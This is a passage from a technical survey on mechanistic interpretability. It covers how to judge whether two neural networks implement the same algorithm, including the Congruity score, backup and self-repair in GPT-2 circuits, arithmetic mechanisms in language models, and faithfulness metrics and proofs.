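| 6 | Counting | Replace each number with how many are smaller, look for two equal results |

They compiled each of the six methods into a transformer, then trained 100 new networks to match it under interchange interventions. The networks had 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high for networks with the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

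This is good evidence that the score can separate algorithms across architectures. The intermediate score also makes sense, because the sorting methods share their first step and differ in what they do next. But the average of 0.43 seems to cover the whole four-by-four grid of sorting methods. If that includes each method compared with itself, the average between different sorting methods is lower.

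### GPT-2 and Pythia

In the next test, models had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who received a drink. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those from a sentence with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

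The result agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A stronger test would compare two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, also scored higher than expected. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that the heads that copy names may be similar.

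They also used the score to compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token in ordinary text and identifying a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but no different for articles and prepositions. Such comparisons might help researchers find parts of a hard task that resemble an easier one, though shared use of grammatical information would be enough to explain the higher congruity.

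The score also equals 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, a flaw that could matter here. Suppose the variants of network 1 all lie close to a central point, while those of network 2 lie at distance 1 from that point in perpendicular directions. Network 2's variants are then about 1.41 from each other but only about 1 from network 1's. Variants of both networks are therefore closer to network 1's variants than to network 2's, and the score is 1 even though the two sets don't overlap.

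This could happen when one model varies much more than the other, perhaps because the models differ in size. We might expect a model with a few altered heads to resemble itself more than it resembles a separately trained model of another size, which would make the score close to 0. The high scores within families are therefore a little surprising. The separate values of p₁ and p₂ would show whether they come from real overlap.

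### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate representations to interpretations, and describe similar representations as necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence. They define the distance D between two interpretations by taking the implementation of either one that is farthest from any implementation of the other. The spread κ of an interpretation is the largest distance between two of its own implementations. Their upper bound is

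D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω,

where d is the distance between the two networks' representations and Δ limits the difference between their outputs. Each δ limits the error in predicting a network's output from any layer with a linear map, and in predicting the layer from the output. The last term, ω, limits how much relevant information about the circuit the representations leave out.

The bound assumes that the distance between implementations measures only differences in certain observable parts, and that at least one implementation of the second interpretation has a suitable representation in the first network's architecture. It is useful only if all its terms are small, and κ is large when an interpretation has very different implementations. The δ terms are also a problem for networks with informative intermediate steps. In network B, neither pair's parity is correlated with the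 final answer, so no linear map can predict the pair parities from the output and δ can't be small.

The lower bound is supposed to show that different representations imply different interpretations:

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

It assumes that a change in the circuit alters the representations by at most L times as much. However, a lemma in the paper's appendix proves that d is never greater than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, so the bound implies nothing beyond the fact that a distance can't be negative.

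A third theorem gives a lower limit on p₁, but it also needs correction. It allows any positive error margin, and a large enough margin makes the limit 1 for every pair of networks, even though p₁ should be about one half when the two sets of variants are identical. The argument works if the margin is at most half the difference between D and κ₁, which requires the two interpretations to be farther apart than the implementations of the first are from each other. The theorems therefore don't establish that similar representations are necessary and sufficient, and the case for Congruity depends mainly on the experiments.

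### How much the method needs to know

Congruity requires knowing which parts of a network can change without affecting the algorithm, but it doesn't require a description of the algorithm itself. In the test on language models, this knowledge came from circuits that other researchers had already found. Sun and Toneva reply that a full circuit isn't necessary, because quick tests can identify components that are unimportant on their own. This takes less work, but a component that seems unimportant on its own may be a backup for another one.

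The two experiments also produced variants in very different ways. For the permutation task, Sun and Toneva trained new networks to match a known algorithm, so the variants covered many architectures. For the language models, they made every variant by altering some heads in the original network. The principle concerns all implementations, and these variants cover only a small part of them. Success on the permutation task is therefore only indirect evidence that the method works on language models.

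Another limitation is that the distance is linear, so it would treat networks as different if they store the same variable in ways that no linear map can relate, as A and C do when C stores its count as a single number. Sun and Toneva note that their framework allows other measures of distance, but more flexible maps would raise the same dilemma here as they do for alignment maps.

### Why the level of description has to be fixed

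It might seem better to call two networks equivalent if they match at any level of description, so that nobody has to choose one. Sun and Toneva prove that this would make every pair of networks with the same function on a task equivalent. They give three constructions:

- Both networks fit a model that goes straight from input to output.
- A larger network can run both of them side by side and average their outputs. Each of the two is then an abstraction of the larger network.
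- If each network has a variable that doesn't affect its output, an invertible relabelling can match the two. This works because one real number can encode several others. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, so a single unused variable has room for all the values in the other network.

Sun and Toneva conclude that a useful comparison has to fix the variables and limit the allowed mappings. They therefore speak of equivalent interpretations rather than equivalent algorithms, because people usually think of an algorithm as independent of any level of description.

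In Congruity, the researcher sets the level by deciding which changes to a network count as harmless. If the allowed changes to network C include replacing a count of 2 with a count of 0, C's variants preserve only the running parity, and C can count as equivalent to A. Otherwise, C's variants preserve the count, which A doesn't have.

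## Redundant, backup and input-dependent mechanisms in language models

Language models don't always have a single algorithm for a task, although asking whether two networks run the same algorithm assumes that each has one. Some models have components that compensate when other components fail, and some seem to handle different versions of a task in different ways.

### The name-completion circuit

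The best-known example comes from the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this and proposed a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Remove any name that appears more than once, which leaves out John.
3. Output the remaining name.

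Their circuit has 26 attention heads, whose main groups correspond to these steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the name-mover heads' attention to John. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. GPT-2 small scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This preserved 87% of the average difference between the two names' scores.

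They then ablated all three name movers, and to their surprise the lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started to supply the right name. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, and the other four worked differently. One, for example, seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

A circuit can do a task well and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side. Either circuit can do the task alone, so removing one doesn't change the model's output. They therefore require that a circuit and the full model perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which they searched for and found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart.

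### Why ablation understates a component's role

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on another prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. The model behaved this way even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backups. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network learns to cope without them.

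*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. In one example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. Measuring only the drop would therefore capture just 40% of the head's direct effect.

The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Repair was usually incomplete, but sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda think this is often acceptable when searching for circuits, because the goal is only to find which components matter, and removing an important head usually still has a visible effect. Heads of borderline importance are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

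### Spare methods and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda describe two ways a network can self-repair without having a second method. In the first, the repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream to a standard size before the model scores the next word. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. By their rough estimate, this replaced about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. In the second, a later component partly cancels an earlier one. If a head adds 1 to the score and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

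The backup name movers do more than this, since they copy names themselves. But Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names on other text, even without ablation. They start copying in this task too if they receive the activations that the main name movers normally read. They may be ordinary name movers that stay inactive when an earlier head has already copied the name. GPT-2 would then have one algorithm with several copies of its last step.

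A network could also keep a different method in reserve. Suppose network F represents parity as 1 for odd and −1 for even. It computes a running parity r, like network A, and separately the result t of a tree of pairs, like network B. Its output is

r + (1 − |r|) · t.

Normally |r| is 1, so t has no effect and the output is r. If we set r to 0, the output becomes t, which is still correct.

The unit t appears to do nothing until someone removes r. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single components in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method removes the main components first, then measures how much more each remaining component matters than before. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a random backup name mover above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure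 that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on at all. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They describe the strength of the signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. For 68 of the 81 later units they tested, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

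contribution = own + γλ.

In 52 of these units γ was negative, so the unit contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing when the network runs normally and 0.5 when the signal is gone. An ablation would make it look like a backup that had just switched on, although it follows the same rule throughout. In network F, by contrast, t's influence does not change linearly with dose, since it is greatest at 0 and absent at 1 and −1.

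In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were heads that oppose the answer. This supports the account for those seven, but the other three didn't fit, and the main experiments covered only one task. If the account is right, a description of the normal algorithm has to include the components that oppose the answer, and there may be no separate backup mechanism to add.

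### The same task on different inputs

The three-step algorithm should fail when both names appear twice, because it would remove both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. GPT-2 small still gave Mary a logit 2.12 higher than John's on average, or odds of about 8 to 1 for Mary over John.

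The original circuit did even better on its own, with a lead of 2.72. When Mary's name appeared three times, the circuit's lead was 3.17 and the full model's was 1.23. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to average out everything else in the model. The original circuit includes the connections that detect the repetition of "John" but not those that detect a repetition of "Mary", so isolating it hid Mary's repetition and the circuit always ruled out John. The full model detects both repetitions, so its lead is smaller.

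New circuits for the altered sentences used the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 more connections for the extra mentions of Mary. One early head mostly attended to whichever name came first, which may help the model decide which name to rule out. These results suggest that the model has one mechanism and that the three steps describe it too crudely. Repeating a name seems to make the model less likely to choose it, without ruling it out.

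However, shared heads alone are weak evidence for a single mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks and finds that those made of whole components overlap substantially in every model tested. In the Gemma-2 models, one search method returned identical circuits for name completion and Boolean logic, which surely need different algorithms. The case for a single mechanism in GPT-2 is stronger because Nainani and colleagues also checked what the heads attended to.

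Other tasks show larger differences between inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it worked about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit did. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs:

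| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 |
| Only one transferred | 86 |
| Neither transferred | 7 |

In one task, the model read which object was in which box and then had to name the object in a given box. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the result is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other. The pairs with no transfer are better evidence of different mechanisms, but there are only seven.

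A single circuit can also hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes. Circuits found separately for each task failed almost completely on the other, and most of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of these circuits. A circuit's good average performance therefore doesn't show that the model treats all the inputs alike.

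It is also a mistake to infer different mechanisms from different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for subject-verb agreement had different connections for common and rare words, but mostly worked on both. The copying circuits they compared are another example. Testing a circuit on the other kind of input is therefore more informative than comparing lists of connections. But this test can mislead if it keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections. In their experiments, keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

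### Rival accounts of arithmetic

Researchers disagree about what kind of method language models use for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly, and many of them responded to a simple pattern. One, for example, is most active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. The answer 158 comes from the combined effect of many such neurons, not from any single one. A classification procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic.

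Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method in which models represent each number on a helix. The helix combines circles of several sizes with a straight line for the number's magnitude. To add a and b, some MLP layers turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. They identify this method with the clock algorithm from modular addition.

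Another account splits the work between an approximate path and an exact one. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Zhou and coauthors, in which MLP layers use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and attention layers use fast waves to find remainders. Lindsey and coauthors reported similar parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. For 27 + 64, one path might narrow the answer to between 85 and 94 while the other gives its last digit, 1, so the answer must be 91. This method needs no carry digit, which fits the earlier evidence that the apparent carry variable in Llama was a parasite feature.

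Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J, so differences between models can't fully explain why these accounts disagree. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the level of description. A neuron that activates most for answers from 150 to 180 responds to part of a slow wave, and one that activates when both numbers are odd responds to a wave that repeats every two numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) connects the levels more directly by identifying 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to waves of particular periods. The model uses these neurons to add hours, days and months in two steps, first computing an ordinary sum and then converting it to the right cycle. For six months after August, it would first compute 14 and then convert that to February.

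The approximate cosets described by McCracken and colleagues also show that a collection of votes can be an orderly algorithm. So even if the neurons in a language model are heuristics, together they could implement an algorithm at a coarser level.

Researchers still disagree about whether the votes pass through a shared representation of a + b. If they do, copying that representation from one problem into another should change the second problem's answer to the first's. If many neurons respond separately to a and b, the copy should change only some of the votes. The accounts also predict different errors, since a loose set of heuristics could fail wherever too few apply, while a rotation should work about equally well for all sums. Nikankin and colleagues' own results are consistent with both accounts, because some of the neurons they studied respond to a single number and others to the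 answer.

Some models may also differ in their methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on models trained only to add. When a model has to write its answer in several pieces, each piece is a sum modulo 1,000, and the model develops circular representations. When the answer is a single piece, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

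### Stability across training and scale

Sun and Toneva took their name-completion circuits for GPT-2 and Pythia from two 2024 studies, by Merullo and coauthors and by Tigges and coauthors. Within each family, the circuit stayed the same across the sizes tested, though the larger Pythia models needed more components for the same interpretation. Tigges and coauthors followed the models through training and found that the heads responsible for a step can change while the algorithm stays the same. Arithmetic may be similar, since Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristics explained most of a model's behaviour even early in training, while the set of heuristics gradually approached its final form.

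The response to damage is less stable. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models. These heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the study compared the models at the point where the lost contribution was 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
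| Restored by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the right name's lead | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did slightly better after the damage, partly because it normally suppresses the leading name much more strongly, so weakening that name removes more suppression. Heads outside the circuit also compensated much less in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. An analysis of a small Pythia model may therefore correctly describe a larger one's normal computation but greatly overestimate how well the larger model withstands damage.

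### Three ways to state a network's algorithm

We could identify a network's algorithm with the path that determines its output in normal running, with that path plus its backups, or with a list of which path it uses for which inputs. These choices can give different verdicts on the same pair of networks. Compare F with two others that represent parity in the same way:

- Network E outputs the running parity r and has no backup.
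- Network G outputs r for strings that start with 0 and the tree's result t for strings that start with 1. It has no backup either.

All three compute the same function.

| Pair | Normal path on strings starting with 0 | Path plus backups on those strings | Normal path on all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | same | different | same |
| E and G | same | same | different |
| F and G | same | different | different |

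Whether E and F respond alike also depends on the intervention. An interchange intervention can only set r to 1 or −1, so F's backup stays inactive and F responds exactly as E does. When r is deleted by setting it to 0, its average over all sixteen strings, E loses its answer but F keeps it. So two networks can pass every interchange test on a variable and still respond differently when someone deletes it.

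The normal path is usually enough to explain ordinary answers, provided it includes any counterweights. Backups matter to anyone who plans to remove or compress parts of a model. For instance, Gupta and colleagues deliberately stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. A larger model might have lost more of its lead, even with the same normal path.

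Listing paths by input is the best choice for predicting behaviour on new kinds of input, but a list with a separate entry for every input is no better than a lookup table. The list is more useful if a simple rule determines which path applies. For example, many standard sorting programs switch to insertion sort when there are few items to sort, and programmers treat the combination as one algorithm with a branch. G also has such a branch, because its first bit selects the method. To describe Qwen's answers about boxes in the same way, researchers would have to find what makes the model treat the eighth object differently from the first.

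## How close a match must be: partial and noisy implementations

Trained networks rarely match a clean algorithm exactly, even on inputs they all handle the same way. For example, the main pizza network for modular addition was off by 3% to 5%. If every deviation counted as a failure, almost no two trained networks would count as implementing the same algorithm, so any usable criterion has to allow some error.

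### Approximate causal abstraction

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replaced the exact equation of causal abstraction with a distance between its two sides. The error is the largest distance over all allowed interventions i, including the choice of input:

error = max over i of dist(τ(Run(Lᵢ)), Run(H_ω(i))).

The algorithm H is an approximate abstraction of the network L with tolerance α if the error is at most α. A tolerance of 0 gives exact abstraction. The researcher chooses the distance used to measure the error, since different researchers may care about different variables.

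Taking the maximum error over all inputs is very strict. Suppose a network matches the running parity on every input except 1,1,1,1, where it always gives the wrong answer. If the distance is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the worst-case error is 1, the same as for a network that is wrong on every input. The average error over the sixteen inputs is only 1/16.

Beckers and colleagues also define an error that averages over inputs but still takes the worst intervention, and another that measures how often a large error occurs. A third version weights the different ways of carrying out an intervention by how likely they are. For example, we could heat a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a model of ordinary heaters can ignore this method because it is so unlikely.

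Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) averages over inputs and interventions. This is practical for language models, where a single failed test would make the worst-case error as large as possible, but the average doesn't show where the failures are. One compromise is to average within each kind of input and report the lowest average.

Small errors in a network's activations can also become large errors in the algorithm's variables, so a tolerance set for the activations may not work for the variables. Suppose we read network C's count by rounding an activation to the nearest whole number. Activations of 1.49 and 1.51 are almost identical, but they give counts of 1 and 2, which have opposite parities.

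### Baselines for IIA

On a balanced yes-or-no task, an IIA of 50% may not indicate even a partial match, because an intervention that does nothing can score that much. In hierarchical equality, suppose we try to replace B2, the variable for whether the second pair matches, but copy a unit that has no effect. The network gives its ordinary answer, which counts as wrong only if B2 has a different value on the source input. With random bits this happens half the time, so the score is 50%.

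The baseline depends on how often the variable takes each value across the inputs. With three kinds of shape, two random shapes match a third of the time. B2 then has the same value on the base and the source with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, so doing nothing scores 56%. If B2 had the same value on 90% of inputs, doing nothing would score 82%.

We can correct for this by computing

(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

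When scores are rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the 0.73 that the best mapping without rotation reached on hierarchical equality, against a baseline of 0.50, becomes 0.46. A score of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.82 becomes only 0.44. Flexible alignment maps need a stricter baseline, the score of the same kind of map on an untrained network. Some maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights, so a similar score on a trained network would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

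### Two networks that each score 90%

Suppose two networks each match an algorithm on 90% of the same 1,000 tests. Each fails 100 tests. If they fail different ones, they disagree on 200, so we can guarantee only 80% agreement. In general, if the networks match the algorithm on fractions p and q of the tests, they must agree on at least p + q − 1 of them. Two scores of 75% guarantee just 50% agreement, which two unrelated networks could reach by chance on a balanced yes-or-no task.

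The actual agreement can be higher. If there are only two possible answers, the networks also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 82% of tests if their failures are independent and on all tests if they fail exactly the same ones.

The guaranteed agreement between networks falls along a chain of comparisons. If each network agrees with the next on 90% of the same tests, the first and third agree on at least 80%, the first and fourth on at least 70%, and after ten links no agreement is guaranteed. This is the numerical version of the sorites problem with quicksort. Comparing every network directly with the same algorithm avoids the problem, because any two networks that each match the algorithm on 90% of the tests agree with each other on at least 80%, however many networks there are.

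Partial matches to the same algorithm don't show that two networks have any step in common, because each network may match a different part. One might match the early steps and the other the late steps. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) describes a similar situation, in which detailed models each cover only part of a coarser one, such as one study of hunting and another of predators in the same forest.

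### Scores that depend on the method

The arithmetic also assumes that the scores measure the networks and not the test. A circuit's faithfulness score is usually the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that it preserves on its own, which was 87% for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this number depends heavily on how the ablation works:

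- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average over sentences, lowered it.
- Ablating at every position in the text, instead of only the positions outside the circuit, also lowered it.

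The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. The circuit is too weak on the first sentence and far too strong on the second, but these errors nearly cancel when the logits are averaged first, so the 98% looks like an excellent match. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in the real circuit, where some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

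A faithfulness score of 100% is a perfect match with the model's behaviour, and a score above 100% departs from it just as a score below does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, which is a much worse match than 87%.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. One compiled transformer calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input of the same length. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the circuit has to include it. Replacing its value with the value from another input of the same length changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. Researchers who used a different ablation method on each of two identical networks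 could therefore find different circuits.

Later work suggests that the problem affects more than the final score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to another, and that small changes in the data or settings lead to very different circuits. They recommend reporting a circuit's stability along with the circuit. For comparisons between networks, the natural control is to repeat the search on a single network, because a difference between two networks' circuits means little if it is no larger than the difference between repeated searches.

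### Statistical tests and proofs

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether circuits meet three strict conditions:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
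- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random usually do.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The name-completion circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

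Despite these failures, the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model does better, not by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever there is too little evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

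Proofs can give guarantees that tests on samples can't. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running the networks on every input.

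| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last proof relies on more of the explanation, so its limit falls further if the explanation is slightly wrong. Proofs of this kind tended to give higher limits for networks that fitted the explanation better. The limit is therefore a graded measure of fit, and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends such proofs for judging how accurate and simple an explanation is. The same proof gave similar limits for all 151 networks, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. This is some evidence that the networks share a method, although the limits concern their accuracy and not their internal steps.

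A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. A low limit can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove its errors stay small.

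Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, accept statistical evidence instead of proof but set an explicit tolerance ε for each step. They check every step on its own and then in sequence, because errors can build up. Ten steps that each fail on 5% of inputs could together fail on 50%. They also calculate confidence intervals for the error rate. With their method, the upper limit is nearly 0.4% even after 1,000 random tests without a failure.

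For small image networks, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies that a circuit stays close to the network for every small change to a set of images. Of the circuits checked only on sample images, 9.5% to 46.5% met this standard, depending on the dataset. For handwritten digits, certified circuits needed about 16 neurons instead of 13, and finding one took ten minutes instead of a third of a second. The method can't yet handle large language models.

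### Several causal models for one network

When an algorithm matches a network on only some of the tests, we can look for the inputs where it does match. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every interchange intervention succeeded. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger considered this too rigid, because one failure is enough to exclude an input. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), they allow some failures and use several causal models, each for the inputs where it works best.

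Their main example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately, and by the last layer they could find only the total. In between, the network seemed to have added the first two numbers on some inputs but not on others. The only fully accurate account of these layers was the trivial one, whose only variable is the total. It had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every layer, but it doesn't describe the steps the network takes to reach the total.

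Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs they assign to a non-trivial model. On a second task, evaluating short logical formulas, single models covered at most about half of the 64 inputs with perfect faithfulness. Combinations of two models covered 75%, and in one case 88%.

If one network uses a non-trivial model on 75% of inputs and another uses the same model on 88%, then by the earlier arithmetic both use it on at least 63% of inputs. This is more informative than saying that both networks match the model fairly well, because it also identifies the inputs on which they match.

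However, the search assigns inputs to a model based on which interventions succeeded, so some of the improvement is automatic. It also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. If it split 1,000 inputs evenly between two models, it would leave out half of all possible swaps. A combined model is more convincing if a simple rule predicts the groups and also holds in tests the search didn't use.

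### The unexplained remainder

When a proposed algorithm fails some tests, the failures may be noise, signs of a second algorithm, or evidence that the proposed algorithm is wrong. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

The network discussed earlier chooses "is" or "are" according to the subject of the sentence. On the false account, it uses the noun nearest the verb. If both nouns have the same number in 90% of sentences, the false account has an IIA of 90%. But it fails whenever the nouns in the source sentence differ in number, while the correct account succeeds every time. These failures refute the false account, although they are only 10% of the tests.

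If the network used the nearest noun in most sentences and the subject in the rest, the failures would also cluster, but the nearest-noun account would succeed in some sentences where the two nouns differ. A model that combines both rules would then be appropriate. Noise is the best explanation when the failures are scattered and no property of the inputs predicts them. Self-repair can complicate the diagnosis, because an intervention may bring in components that don't affect the normal answer.

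Comparing a network's failures with a second network's is another way to check whether they are noise. If two networks each fail 100 of 1,000 tests independently, we expect them to fail about 10 of the same tests. If they share 80 failures, the failures are probably not noise. The tests that both fail may be harder, or both networks may follow an algorithm that nobody has proposed yet, in which case they resemble each other more than either resembles the algorithm being tested.

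### Degrees of sameness or a threshold

Any threshold separates some networks that hardly differ. If the threshold is 90%, networks that score 89.9% and 90.1% get opposite verdicts, and a different ablation method could reverse them. Treating sameness as a matter of degree avoids this problem. It also shows how much agreement may be lost over a chain of comparisons, which a series of "same" verdicts would hide.

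A threshold is useful because people often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to apply an explanation of a small model to a large one. If every network is compared with one reference algorithm, a threshold also keeps "implements the same algorithm" a transitive relation, though two networks that pass can differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance. An analyst who needs any two networks to agree on 90% of tests therefore has to require each to match the algorithm on 95%.

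It seems best to report the degree of match and choose a threshold that suits the purpose. An average may be enough to predict how often a model answers correctly, but ruling out a particular error requires a limit on the worst mismatch among the inputs where that error could occur. In either case, the analyst should choose the threshold before seeing the scores, because the choice can decide whether a causal model counts as a match. On the logic task of Pîslar and colleagues, for example, every causal model covered all the inputs when the required faithfulness was 80%, but no single model covered much more than half when it was 100%.
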